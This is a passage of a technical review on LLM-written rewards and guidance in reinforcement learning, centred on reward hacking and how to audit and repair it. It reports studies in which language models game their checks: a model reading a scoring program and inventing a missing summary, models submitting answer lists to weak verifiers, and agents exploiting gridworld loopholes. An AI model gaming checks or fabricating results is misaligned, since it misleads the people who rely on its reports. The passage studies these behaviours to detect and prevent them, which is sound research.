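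The main fault was flooding in the robot tasks and misunderstandings in MiniGrid. There, action 0 means "turn left" and action 2 means "move forward", but the language model sometimes treated the numbers as compass directions. If a function rewards action 0 as though it moved the agent up the grid, the agent will learn to spin on the spot.

The model also used information that the environment does not provide. The following line is a made-up example:

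```python
if info.get("has_key", False):
    reward = reward + 0.2
```

The program that runs these tasks stores what the agent holds in a field called `carrying` and has no field called `has_key`, so the line always gets the value `False`. It never gives a reward and never causes an error, so a test that only checks whether the code runs will accept it. To the agent, this function is the same as one whose rewards are too small.

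### An agent that walked in circles

One of the functions for DoorKey-8×8 gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent collected a lot of reward by walking in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. The language model wrote this function even though the prompt included an instruction to use one-time bonuses and avoid continuous rewards.

The incentive is the same as in the earlier loitering calculation, except that the agent has to keep moving and gets no reward for turning. Suppose it walks around a small block in laps of 12 moves, eight forward and four turns, and the function rewards only the forward moves.

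| What the agent does | Discounted return | Undiscounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Walks in circles for all 640 steps | 1.33 | 8.5 |
| Reaches the goal in 20 steps, 15 of them forward | 1.07 | 1.3 |

Circling earns more of the quantity the algorithm maximises than solving the task does. On a training curve, which usually shows the undiscounted total, it scores more than six times as high. Comparing success rates with the unaided agent would not have revealed the problem either, because 5% is slightly better than the 2.3% that agents reached with the task reward alone.

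Smaller rewards can be nearly as harmful. The first example of a written reward gave 0.2 for the key and 0.25 for the door, but it also gave 0.01 for every step on which the agent held the key and subtracted 0.02 per step late in the episode. With only the one-time rewards, an agent that picks up the key after 10 steps and then wanders gets a return of 0.18. The reward for holding the key raises this to about 1.08, and the late penalty lowers it by less than 0.01 because of discounting. An agent that finishes in 40 steps gets at most 1.25, since the rewards stop when the episode ends. Wandering therefore yields at least 86% of the return for a complete solution, up from about 18% with only the one-time rewards.

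In a test of 500 episodes, agents trained on this function reached the goal 29% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 then removed the reward for holding the key and added one for getting further to the right than before, which raised success to 67%. The reward for moving right suits DoorKey, where the goal is always in the bottom right-hand corner, but would mislead an agent in a mirrored grid. A second revision increased the milestone rewards to 0.5 and added more rewards for exploration, and success reached 78%. The last version removed the exploration rewards and penalised the agent for staying still for more than 60 steps. After full training, the agent succeeded 99% of the time.

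### Auditing a written reward

The procedure below follows the one that Wang and colleagues automated, with an added step in which someone looks at the agent's behaviour.

1. Log task success separately from the training reward. The environment should report success, and the written code should have no influence on it.
2. Train a policy on the written reward for a short time. The probes lasted 500 episodes in MiniGrid and 200 in MuJoCo.
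3. Flag the function if the mean reward per episode, written payments included, is above 0.5 while the success rate is below 0.2.
4. Watch some episodes and find out which behaviour earns the reward.
5. Revise the code. The language model receives its previous function, the two measurements and a description of the fault.
6. Test the new function on a policy that starts from scratch, and repeat if necessary.

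The automated version stops when success reaches 95% or after three revisions, then trains a new policy for 3,000 episodes. A second rule flags the rewards as too weak if both the mean reward and the success rate are below 0.1. A third is meant to detect a plateau, but it requires more than 1,000 test episodes, so it could never apply in the 500-episode tests.

The separate log matters because faults can be concentrated in the outputs that raise the reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the outputs of multimodal language models before and after reinforcement learning. In several settings, outputs that had gained training reward were more likely than outputs in general to fail a separate check. Those outputs would look like progress in the average reward.

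The success rate is also not enough to detect exploitation when the task specifies how the agent should reach the goal. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated humanoid that should walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while staying in contact with it. When trained with a reward from Eureka, the humanoid threw the package. This counted as a success because the package reached the target, so the high-reward, low-success rule would not have flagged it.

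To detect such behaviour, Lee and colleagues had a vision-language model divide the instruction into subtasks and score videos of the trained policy on each one. The system keeps the reward whose policy has the best average score and revises it using the model's written comments. On 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks, its policies followed the instructions closely, although on some tasks they succeeded less often than Eureka's. A vision-language model also provided the final scores for following instructions, so some of the advantage may come from selecting behaviour that such models score highly, though a person can easily confirm whether a policy pushes a package or throws it.

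### When the alarm is false

A mean reward above 0.5 with little success can occur without exploitation. Suppose an agent has learned to pick up the key and open the door in every episode, earning 0.45, but reaches the goal only 15% of the time. If the goal pays about 0.9 on average, the mean reward is 0.59. The rule flags this function even though the agent is close to solving the task and may only need more training.

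A cut-off that takes the one-time payments into account would avoid this particular mistake. Let $M$ be the sum of all the one-time payments in the function. The goal pays at most 1, so if the code contains no other positive payments,

$$\text{mean reward per episode} \le M + \text{success rate}$$

In the example, the limit is $0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60$, and the agent stays below it. If the agent that walked in circles could also earn 0.45 in one-time payments, its limit would be about 0.50, far below the 8.5 it can earn from walking. Any excess over the limit must come from repeated payments. The formula does not show whether those payments do harm, but an excess gives the designer a reason to check them.

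Wang and colleagues tested their rules by removing one at a time and repeating the whole process with three seeds. The table gives average success after full training.

| Task | All rules | Without the high-reward, low-success rule | Without the weak-payment rule | Without the plateau rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 93% | 95% | 64% | 97% |
| KeyCorridor | 71% | 100% | 100% | 18% |

Removing the high-reward, low-success rule raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. The explanation offered is that false alarms had made the language model revise functions that were already good. This is plausible but uncertain. In the last column, success fell to 18% after the plateau rule was removed, even though that rule never applied in these tests and removing it could not have affected the result. With three seeds, a single failed run can lower the average by 33 points, so one or two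 bad functions could explain any of the large differences in the table.

The evidence of false alarms is much stronger in the running and hopping tasks. These have no test for success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero, while the mean reward was around 2,000. The rule therefore flagged reward hacking after every test, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of its reward.

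Replacing the rule with one that compares the first and second halves of the test run stopped these alarms but did not clearly improve the robots' performance. On the running task, the average return was 2,215 after revision and 2,190 with a single written reward. On the hopping task, the agents needed more training rather than a revised reward. Their average return was 472 after revision, compared with 882 when they trained on the original reward for 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000.

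*MIRA* (Zhang, Xu and Sun, 2025) presents a more optimistic result. Its system also monitors training and has a language model edit the reward when the measurements look wrong. The paper reports that the system corrected faulty initial rewards in MuJoCo and improved final performance. However, the system also trains a network that adjusts the reward to agree with the actual outcomes, so some of the improvement may come from that network and not from the edits.

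### What made the revised functions better

When a language model revises a reward function, the agent gets more training episodes, and the model gets another attempt, a list of common mistakes and a specific warning. Wang and colleagues used a series of controls to separate the effects of these changes.

| Method | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| One function, with training extended to 4,500 episodes | 57.9% | 54.8% |
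| Best of three independent functions | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Revision with success rate and mean reward only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revision with the same numbers and a fixed list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revision with the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Extra training did not help on DoorKey, because an agent with a faulty reward keeps learning from it. Numbers alone helped little on KeyCorridor either. The fixed list, which contained an instruction not to reward every step and an explanation of the action numbers, closed most of the gap between the numbers-only condition and the full system on both tasks.

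The specific warnings may help, but ten seeds were too few to show that they do. On DoorKey, the ten-point difference between the last two rows comes almost entirely from one seed, where the success rate was 1% with the fixed list and 100% with the full system. In the worked example, the model improved the reward function without any warnings. Neither the high-reward, low-success rule nor the weak-payment rule applies at a success rate of 29% or more, and the tests were too short for the plateau rule, so the fixed list and the measurements must have been enough.

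If the list provides most of the benefit, the model could be given it before writing its first function. The paper later tests this with a longer initial prompt that documents every field and action and warns against repeated rewards. Both conditions started from the same function and used three language models: Claude Haiku 4.5, the newer Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Model | DoorKey-8×8, first function | DoorKey-8×8, after revision | KeyCorridor, first function | KeyCorridor, after revision |
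|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. This is only weak evidence that revision doesn't help, because several of the tests had little power. With Claude Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, revision improved four of the ten seeds and left six unchanged. There are 16 ways to assign plus and minus signs to four differences, so the smallest possible p-value for that test was 2/16, or 0.125, even before correction. On DoorKey, DeepSeek V4 Pro had no room to improve.

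The results do weaken the original claim for revision. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 79.2% of the time with its first function when it had the longer prompt, compared with 58.3% in the main experiment, so part of the apparent gain from revision probably came from information missing at the start. None of the functions in the new test used an undocumented field or an invalid action number. (The automatic check could not detect a valid action number with the wrong meaning.)

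Diagnosis also had no clear advantage over a small search that used the same number of model calls and training episodes. In the search, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two reward functions and revised the better one twice using only the measurements. Agents were then fully trained on the best of the four. They succeeded 98.4% of the time on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for diagnosis and revision, though neither difference is statistically clear. Choosing a function by task success can apparently make up for not knowing what is wrong with it, at least when a few attempts are likely to include a good one.

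### Do more capable agents exploit rewards more?

A written reward that passes the audit may still fail when the designer trains for longer or uses a larger network. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave agents faulty rewards and varied model size, action precision, observation noise and training length. More capable agents often earned more of the training reward but less of the true reward. In some cases, agents behaved differently once they passed a certain level of capability, and the true reward fell sharply.

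Later results on language models are mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) also found a threshold in a coding environment, with visible hacking appearing only above a certain model size. By that size, the models could also predict what the automatic evaluator would accept. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that hacking in small grid worlds persisted in models of up to 14 billion parameters, and that changing the prompt or the amount of exploration did not remove it.

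*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend in coding agents. The agents could see one set of tests but not a second. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. Stronger models had a smaller gap, though even the strongest did worse on the hidden tests.

These results are compatible because capability can mean different things. A coding agent reads a written specification, so a stronger model may be better at understanding what the designer wanted as well as at passing tests. A PPO agent in DoorKey receives only observations and rewards. A larger network or a longer run makes it better at earning the reward but gives it no more information about the designer's intention. This is closer to the 2022 experiments, so a designer who upgrades the training algorithm should repeat the audit.

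### Repairing the fault

Fixing some exploits requires changing the environment instead of the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases in which the reward favours the wrong behaviour from cases in which the agent finds a bug or a missing rule, but acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. The agent that walked in circles needed a different reward, while the hallucinating NetHack agent needed a better test for the Oracle.

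For a flooded reward, the simplest fix is to remove the repeated bonus or give it only once. Instead of giving 0.02 for every forward step, the function could give 0.02 the first time the agent enters each tile, so that a second lap earns nothing. If the bonus is for a step that every solution requires, such as opening the locked door, the agent cannot earn more by stopping afterwards than by going on to the goal. Bonuses for optional steps can still cause detours, as with the useless key in the grid with an open door.

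A designer can remove that risk as well by turning the milestones into potentials:

```python
phi = 0 if done else 0.2 * had_key + 0.25 * door_opened
total = reward + 0.99 * phi - memory["phi"]
memory["phi"] = phi
```

Here `had_key` and `door_opened` change from 0 to 1 when the agent first reaches the milestone, and `memory["phi"]` starts each episode at zero. The 0.99 has to match the training discount factor, and `done` has to be true at the time limit if the algorithm treats the limit as a real ending. Picking up the key now gives an immediate reward of 0.198, but in the example from the first section the complete run still receives 0.63 in total and the wandering agent receives zero, the same as with the task reward.

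Wang and colleagues describe ordinary milestone rewards as approximations to this form. Their reward functions lacked the correction for discounting, and some included penalties that do not fit the form at all, so the shaping theorem did not apply to them.

Misunderstandings of the interface need different fixes. The easiest is complete documentation, and a program can check the reward code for fields that do not exist. Before training, the designer can also run the code on a few scripted episodes in which the agent spins on the spot, walks in circles, only picks up the key, or completes the task. The code is faulty if the complete run does not earn the most, or if picking up the key earns nothing when it should earn 0.2. Giving the language model more information does not always help, though. Average success over five seeds rose from 55.2% to 86.8% when the descriptions of events were removed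 from the KeyCorridor prompt and from the data available to the code. The descriptions may have encouraged the model to write overly specific rules, but results on this task vary so much that the size of the effect is uncertain.

Adding a penalty for each exploit is a less attractive fix. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that every extra component of a reward gives the policy something new to exploit. For example, a penalty for standing still can make an agent pace back and forth. If a particular reward term causes the exploit, removing that term is usually safer than adding another to offset it.

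Another approach leaves the reward code unchanged and reduces its influence on the agent during training. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gives rewards less weight where several value estimates disagree or where simulated human annotators disagree. The paper reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking, but the method assumes that faults are greatest where uncertainty is high. This may not hold for code that consistently gives a reward of 0.02 for every forward step, because after enough laps the value estimates would probably agree that walking in circles earns a high reward.

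After any repair, the designer needs a hidden success test, one that played no part in the revisions, because a measure that guided them, like Eureka's fitness function, can't be used to detect its own errors. In DoorKey the risk is small because reaching the goal is the whole task, and new grid layouts are probably a sufficient test. For the kettle in Eureka's two-handed task, a useful hidden test would measure how much water ends up in the bucket and not just where the spout is. If the designer revises the reward to correct a fault found by the hidden test, that test is no longer independent, and the next version needs a new one.

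## Choosing between guided exploration and a written reward

A hidden success test can show that an agent has exploited its reward, but only after training. To reduce the risk of a wasted training run, the designer can start with a use of the language model whose likely errors they can tolerate or detect. The table compares the main uses. A wrong optimum is a policy that earns the highest training reward but that the designer would reject.

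| What the language model does | Can it create a new wrong optimum? | Can it make an existing flaw easier to find? | Can it pay for events that did not happen? | Can it leave needed behaviour untried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests moves or starting values | No, if every action keeps some probability | Yes | No | Yes, until the agent's own exploration makes up for bad advice |
| Restricts the agent's actions | Yes, if the best action is missing | Yes | No | Yes, permanently |
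| Scores states, which enter as potentials | No | Yes | Yes, but the payments cancel | Yes, if the scores point the wrong way |
| Suggests goals that earn a reward | Yes | Yes | Yes, after a false match | Yes, if a needed goal is not on the list |
| Judges events that earn a reward | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the judge or the caption is wrong | Yes, if the judge misses real successes |
| Writes reward code | Yes, though selection by fitness removes some | Yes, including flaws in a fitness function | Yes, if the code misreads the state | Yes, if payments hold the agent back |

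An agent can be rewarded for something that did not happen only if there is a faulty check, such as a similarity test, a judge or a line of code that reads the wrong field. ELLM's rewards for mining grass were a different kind of error, because the agent did mine the grass and the mistake was suggesting it as a goal.

Guided exploration looks safest in this table, but its safety depends on a sound task reward, because guidance can make an existing flaw in that reward easier for the agent to find.

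### Guidance towards a flaw

Suppose that a bug in DoorKey pays the full reward for an odd sequence of eight moves near the start, while the intended solution takes one particular sequence of 20. An agent that picks at random among the five useful actions finds the bug about once in 390,000 attempts. With one attempt per episode, it has a 0.8% chance of finding the bug in 3,000 episodes. Now suppose that a language model has information about the bug and guides the agent by giving each of the eight moves a probability of one half. The agent would then find the bug once in 256 attempts, or about 12 times in 3,000 episodes.

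The best policy is the same with or without the language model's advice, since exploiting the bug yields reward sooner than reaching the goal does. By the test for a changed objective, the advice is therefore acceptable. But it leads the agent to exploit, almost at once, a bug that would probably have stayed harmless throughout training.

Guidance can also make an agent less likely to find the bug. A model that correctly infers what the designer wanted might give each of the eight moves a probability of only 0.05, so an agent following its advice would find the bug about once in 26 billion attempts. This protection is temporary. If half of the episodes run without advice, the chance of finding the bug in 3,000 episodes is back to about 0.4%, and it grows with further training.

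### When the language model is itself the agent

The experiments most relevant to this problem train a language model to act, so the knowledge and the policy are in the same network. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* used the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid worlds in which the agent trains on an observed reward while a hidden score measures how well it does what the designer wants. In Boat Race, the observed reward is given for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the hidden score measures progress around the circuit.

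Qwen2.5 models of four sizes all learned to step back and forth over a single arrow tile. The two largest earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training in the game and earned 24 on the observed reward and 48 on the hidden score. The exploit therefore earned no more observed reward than completing laps. The trained models found the exploit first, and the algorithm reinforced it before they had tried a lap.

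In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a penalised tile, but the penalty reduces the observed reward only while a supervisor is present. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 on the observed reward and 25 on the hidden score. Prompting a smaller model to visit unexplored parts of the grid only delayed its move to the shortcut.

Reinforcement learning does widen this gap, as the paper describes, but both scores improved. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model scored −62.5 on both measures. Training raised the hidden score by almost 90 points and the observed reward by more. The agent got better at what the designer wanted but stopped short of the safe route.

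Mistaken knowledge can do similar harm when the reward is sound. In Island Navigation, where the observed reward and the hidden score are the same, the smaller models mistook water tiles for the goal. Training reinforced this mistake because entering the water ends the episode, and ending it quickly scored better than wandering and losing 1 point per step. One of the 14-billion-parameter runs learned to reach the real goal, but the others did not do so reliably.

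The same paper reports exploits by larger models without training, but this evidence is weaker because the prompts mentioned neither the reward nor the objective. A model can't deliberately pursue a reward it has never seen. When the experimenters told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9 to 22.

### Knowledge of the checker

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. The model opened the scoring program, found that it only checked the format of each answer, and made up a summary of the missing article.

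For more systematic evidence than that one transcript, they compared four pairs of openly available models, each pair being the same model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the trained model exploited its instructions more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Some of this increase may come from greater competence, since the original models sometimes could not get far enough into a task to cheat. Telling a model not to use a particular exploit substantially reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

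*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) comes closer to testing the effect of knowledge. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave language models documents about reward hacks, then trained them in environments that such hacks could exploit. The documents changed what the models knew without changing the rewards. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite this work as evidence that rewarding exploits can also encourage worse behaviour elsewhere, such as sabotaging code.

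A model's knowledge does little harm if the check has no loopholes. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked language models to find a rule that separates eastbound from westbound trains, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A weak checker accepts anything that labels the listed trains correctly, including a plain list of the eastbound ones. A strict checker renames all the trains and cars before testing the answer, which breaks a list of names but not a real rule.

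Two copies of the same seven-billion-parameter model were trained, one against a weak checker and one against a strict one. With the weak checker, the two scores rose together for about 250 steps and then separated, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the weak checker caused the behaviour, although it comes from one set of tasks and one fairly small model.

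Among finished models, capability had no consistent effect on how often they submitted a disguised or open list. GPT-5 did so in only four of 1,000 tasks, while the much smaller GPT-5 Nano did so in 368. But GPT-5 Mini submitted more lists when it had more time to reason, from none at the lowest setting to more than 80 at the highest.

### How much carries over to a separate agent

None of these four studies trained a separate agent with advice from a language model, so the size of the risk in that setup is unknown. The calculation for the DoorKey bug still applies, since it assumes only that advice makes the exploit more likely. The problem in Boat Race probably applies too. The algorithm used there compares four attempts from the same starting point and reinforces the better ones. If all four attempts follow the same habit, there is no better one to reinforce. A PPO agent that follows strong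 advice in every episode would have a similar problem, whereas one that spends half its episodes without advice could still find a different behavior.

Other parts of the evidence apply less well to a PPO agent in DoorKey, which can't read its scoring program or infer a checker's behavior from the wording of a task. It learns about a flaw only by reaching it. There is also no reason to expect an agent that has learned to walk in circles to start sabotaging code, because it has no concept of either.

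When the agent is separate from the language model, it receives the model's knowledge as a list of goals, a set of probabilities or some scores, which a person can inspect. If the model keeps recommending an odd sequence of moves, the designer can see the recommendation before the agent has learned it. Such inspection has limits, as the hallucinating NetHack agent shows. Motif's reward favoured only sensible things like survival, but the agent found the loophole itself, an example of misalignment by composition.

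When the scoring rules are in doubt, it also seems sensible to tell the adviser what the designer intends and leave out the exact rules. LLM-Explorer's prompts list the points and penalties in each game, and a model that reads them may notice either the intended strategy or a loophole. The studies above did not test this precaution, and leaving out the rules could make the advice worse.

### Language models as policies and as sources of reward

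A designer needs a method that works as well as one that is safe. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) compared two uses of language models in four domains: web-page tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack, and MetaWorld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. In the first, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose every action. In the second, a smaller open model supplied a reward, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent trained on that reward alone.

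GPT-4o did about as well as the trained agents on the web tasks but worse in the other three domains, even though its prompts included worked examples and rounds of self-criticism. Klissarov and colleagues had picked five difficult web tasks, on which earlier systems had done badly. A likely reason for GPT-4o's uneven results is that it could not reliably predict the effects of its actions. In a separate test, it predicted the next observation correctly 65% of the time on the web tasks, 28% of the time in Wordle and never in NetHack.

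The trained agents had an advantage in this comparison because they could practise and GPT-4o could not, so Klissarov and colleagues also trained a language model to act. With a million steps of experience, a model that imitated an expert succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 72% for an agent trained on a language model's reward. But imitation required a large set of expert demonstrations and about 350 times as much computation. A language model that learned to act by reinforcement learning alone succeeded only 9% of the time.

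They also compared four ways of getting a reward from a language model. Asking for preferences between pairs of observations, as Motif does, was the only method that worked in every domain. Asking for a score from 0 to 5 did nearly as well on the web tasks but much worse in NetHack. Having the model write reward code did well only where the code had access to suitable variables. Similarity between embeddings, which ELLM uses to match goals, did worst.

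These results do not settle the choice between guided exploration and a written reward. No agent learned from GPT-4o's moves, so they were not an exploration prior. The code condition, as Klissarov and colleagues describe it, updated the reward program during training but lacked Eureka's main strength, which is searching through many programs with a separate fitness function.

### Letting the model write the policy

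A language model can also write a program that chooses actions, which avoids querying the model at every step. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, 2026) presents a version called PromptPO, which keeps the reward fixed. Google's Gemini 3 Pro receives Python descriptions of the observations and actions, along with the reward function's source code, but not the rules by which the environment changes.

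The model writes a function that summarises an episode, for instance by average speed. It then writes ten candidate policies, and the system runs each one in the environment. The system sends the policy with the highest return back to the model, along with its summary. The model comments on the result and writes ten new candidates.

PromptPO matched or beat the best standard algorithm in 15 of 19 environments, averaged over three seeds. It needed fewer environment steps in 14 of them, and less than a tenth as many in 11. Two of the 15 were ties in which neither method found a good policy. Both were random grid worlds where the agent had to visit two special cells in the right order before the goal gave a reward. When the prompt explained the two cells, PromptPO wrote a policy that visited them.

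PromptPO fell behind only on four of the six MuJoCo tasks, where a policy has to set the torque at each joint. It did well on four MetaWorld tasks where an action moves the robot's gripper by a chosen distance, which is much easier to reason about in words. In both environments it wrote simple controllers that correct an error in proportion to its size, but a running or hopping body probably needs something more complicated.

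Because the reward stays fixed, PromptPO can't create a wrong optimum, but it may find an existing one unusually fast. The model reads the reward's source code and is told to maximise the reward, so it could discover a loophole without taking any steps in the environment. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt had used three of the environments, which involve insulin doses, pandemic rules and motorway traffic, in their research on faulty rewards. PromptPO got higher returns than PPO on two of them, but the published returns are calculated under the given reward, so they don't show whether the policies also did better at what a doctor or a traffic planner would want. A person can at least read the resulting program, which is harder with a neural network.

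### What each use requires

Practical requirements often rule out some of these options before their risks become relevant. The table gives the requirements of the published systems as examples, and other versions may need more or less.

| Use and example | What the language model reads | What decides success | Training runs | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests moves (LLM-Explorer) | Task description and recent actions | The task reward | One | Two per episode |
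| Suggests goals that pay (ELLM) | Captions of states | A similarity test on captions of events, then the task reward | Pretraining, then one per task | One per new description |
| Judges events (Motif) | Messages from recorded games | The model's preferences, with or without the task reward | One, after training the reward model | 500,000 comparisons |
| Proposes and judges tasks (Voyager) | The player's state as text | The model's verdict | None | Several per round |
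| Writes a reward and revises it | Documentation of fields and actions | A separate record of task success | A few short tests and one full run | One, plus up to three revisions |
| Searches over written rewards (Eureka) | Source code for the observations | A fitness function | Up to 80 per search | 80 programs per search |
| Writes the policy (PromptPO) | Descriptions of observations and actions, and the reward's source code | The task reward | None | Ten programs per round, plus comments |

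The methods differ in what they need from a simulator. ELLM's captioner needs access to the simulator's internal state, unless the designer trains a captioner on images. Eureka needs a simulator fast enough to train dozens of policies. PromptPO and LLM-Explorer need only an environment the agent can act in, although a real robot would have to withstand the early attempts without breaking.

A missing requirement can make a method useless. On MetaWorld, Klissarov and colleagues had GPT-4o write reward code from information about the robot's position. Success was 5% without background knowledge about how the environment works and 76% with it. With camera images instead, success was 0% without an expert demonstration and 79% with one. A small vision-language model that compared images reached 72% with neither, so preferences are a good option when nobody can supply documentation or demonstrations.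 (The three high figures have error margins of 6 to 8 points, so their order means little.)

Preferences also require a model that understands the domain. In a MetaWorld task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, the preference reward produced only 15% success. Training the model on about 100 images captioned by GPT-4o improved this considerably. Klissarov and colleagues also changed the meaning of the colours in Wordle, and the model's preferences then bore little relation to good play until the prompt explained the new rules. An agent trained on the uncorrected preferences would have had the wrong objective even though the code was correct.

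The number of model calls can also depend on which parts of the reward the designer wants to leave out. Motif divides its reward by a count of repeated messages. Counting repeats is easy in NetHack but difficult with camera images. Klissarov and colleagues replaced the count by asking the language model to compare short sequences and prefer those with less repetition. This worked about as well, but only when the model kept labelling new experience during training and the reward took earlier observations into account. Performance collapsed when the labels were collected in advance.

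### DoorKey with a reliable goal signal

In DoorKey, the designer wants the agent to reach the goal, and the environment reliably detects when it does, so there is no reason to replace the task reward. But agents rarely find that reward on the 8×8 grid.

Using the language model to suggest moves would leave the objective unchanged, but the suggestions would have to be very accurate. If the agent has to make 20 correct moves in a row, a probability of 0.5 for each is far too low for a run of 3,000 episodes. At 0.8, the agent would succeed about once in 87 attempts, or about 35 times in the run. Many routes lead to the goal, so the suggestions need not be quite this accurate. But they would still depend on the agent's position and direction, so the model would need an accurate caption at every step.

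Milestones require much less of the language model, which only has to name picking up the key and opening the door as progress. The environment already records both events, so the designer can reward them with potentials, which leave the best policy unchanged. Klissarov and colleagues found that a preference reward on this grid gave high values to the same two events, and that agents trained on it reached high success in a fraction of the usual number of steps. Neither that reward nor the human-written milestones with which agents solved the grid every time took the form of potentials, so agents may learn more slowly with potentials.

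It therefore makes sense to try potentials first, in a short run that logs success separately. If the agent makes no progress, the designer can switch to one-time rewards for the key and the door and apply the audit procedure to the result.

If the designer needs the grid solved but doesn't need a network to learn how, the language model could write the policy. PromptPO solved three random grid worlds this way with its first batch of programs. However, it was given the whole layout, while the DoorKey agent sees only seven tiles by seven. PromptPO also failed when cells had to be visited in a set order, so it may also struggle with DoorKey. DoorKey may be easier in this respect, because those cells were identified by arbitrary numbers, and a language model already knows what keys are for. Testing a written policy takes only a few episodes, and the goal signal shows whether it worked.

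### A robot hand with a success metric

For the Shadow Hand, the designer has a fast simulator, its source code and a count of the target orientations reached. General knowledge about hands does not include the torques for five fingers, so suggested moves are unlikely to help much. PromptPO's weakness on joint torques also suggests this. A language model can instead list the quantities that matter, such as the angle to the target and the speed of the object, and make a first attempt at combining them into a reward.

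A search over written rewards suits this case, with the number of targets as the fitness function. If 80 training runs are too many, the designer can try fewer reward programs or filter them before training, as CARD does.

The main risk is that a policy exploits the success metric, for example by jamming the object against the palm in a way that would break a real finger. If one program in 100 produces such a policy, a search over 80 independent programs has a 55% chance of including at least one. A second measure, such as the force on each finger, might detect nine out of ten of these policies, which would reduce the chance that any of them passes both measures to about 8%.

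The second measure takes little compute compared with the training. But once it has helped to choose the reward program, the hidden test has to measure something else before the policy runs on real hardware.

### An open-ended world with no task reward

A world like Minecraft may have no task reward. An exploration prior is then not enough on its own, because something still has to determine which behaviour the agent should keep. If a language model makes that decision, its standard of success becomes the objective, even if the designers don't call it a reward.

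It makes sense to let the language model propose tasks freely but to restrict its role in judging whether they were completed, because false judgments do more lasting harm than bad proposals. Many Minecraft tasks leave evidence that a program can check, such as three more planks in the inventory. The model's judgment is then needed only for tasks like building a house, which no simple program can check.

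A further check for those tasks, suggested by the renaming test in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, is to change the details that should not matter and try again. For a skill, this could mean using a new world with a different layout. If the judge accepts 5% of failures and two programs in 100 work, as in the earlier example, about five faulty programs pass when each is tried once. Requiring every program to pass in three different worlds reduces the expected number of faulty ones to about 0.01, provided that the working programs work every time and the judge's errors are independent.

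The errors will often be correlated. A judge that accepts a house without a roof in one world will probably accept it in all three. Helff and colleagues could rule out lists of names because they knew exactly which details a real rule should ignore, but nobody can define a house that precisely. For tasks like this, people need to rate a sample of the results, including some that the judge rejected.

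The system should use those ratings to measure the judge's error rate, not for training. If the error rate is too high for some type of task, the designer can still let the agent practice it but keep the resulting programs out of the library. Voyager's developers went further and excluded tasks the judge could not check.
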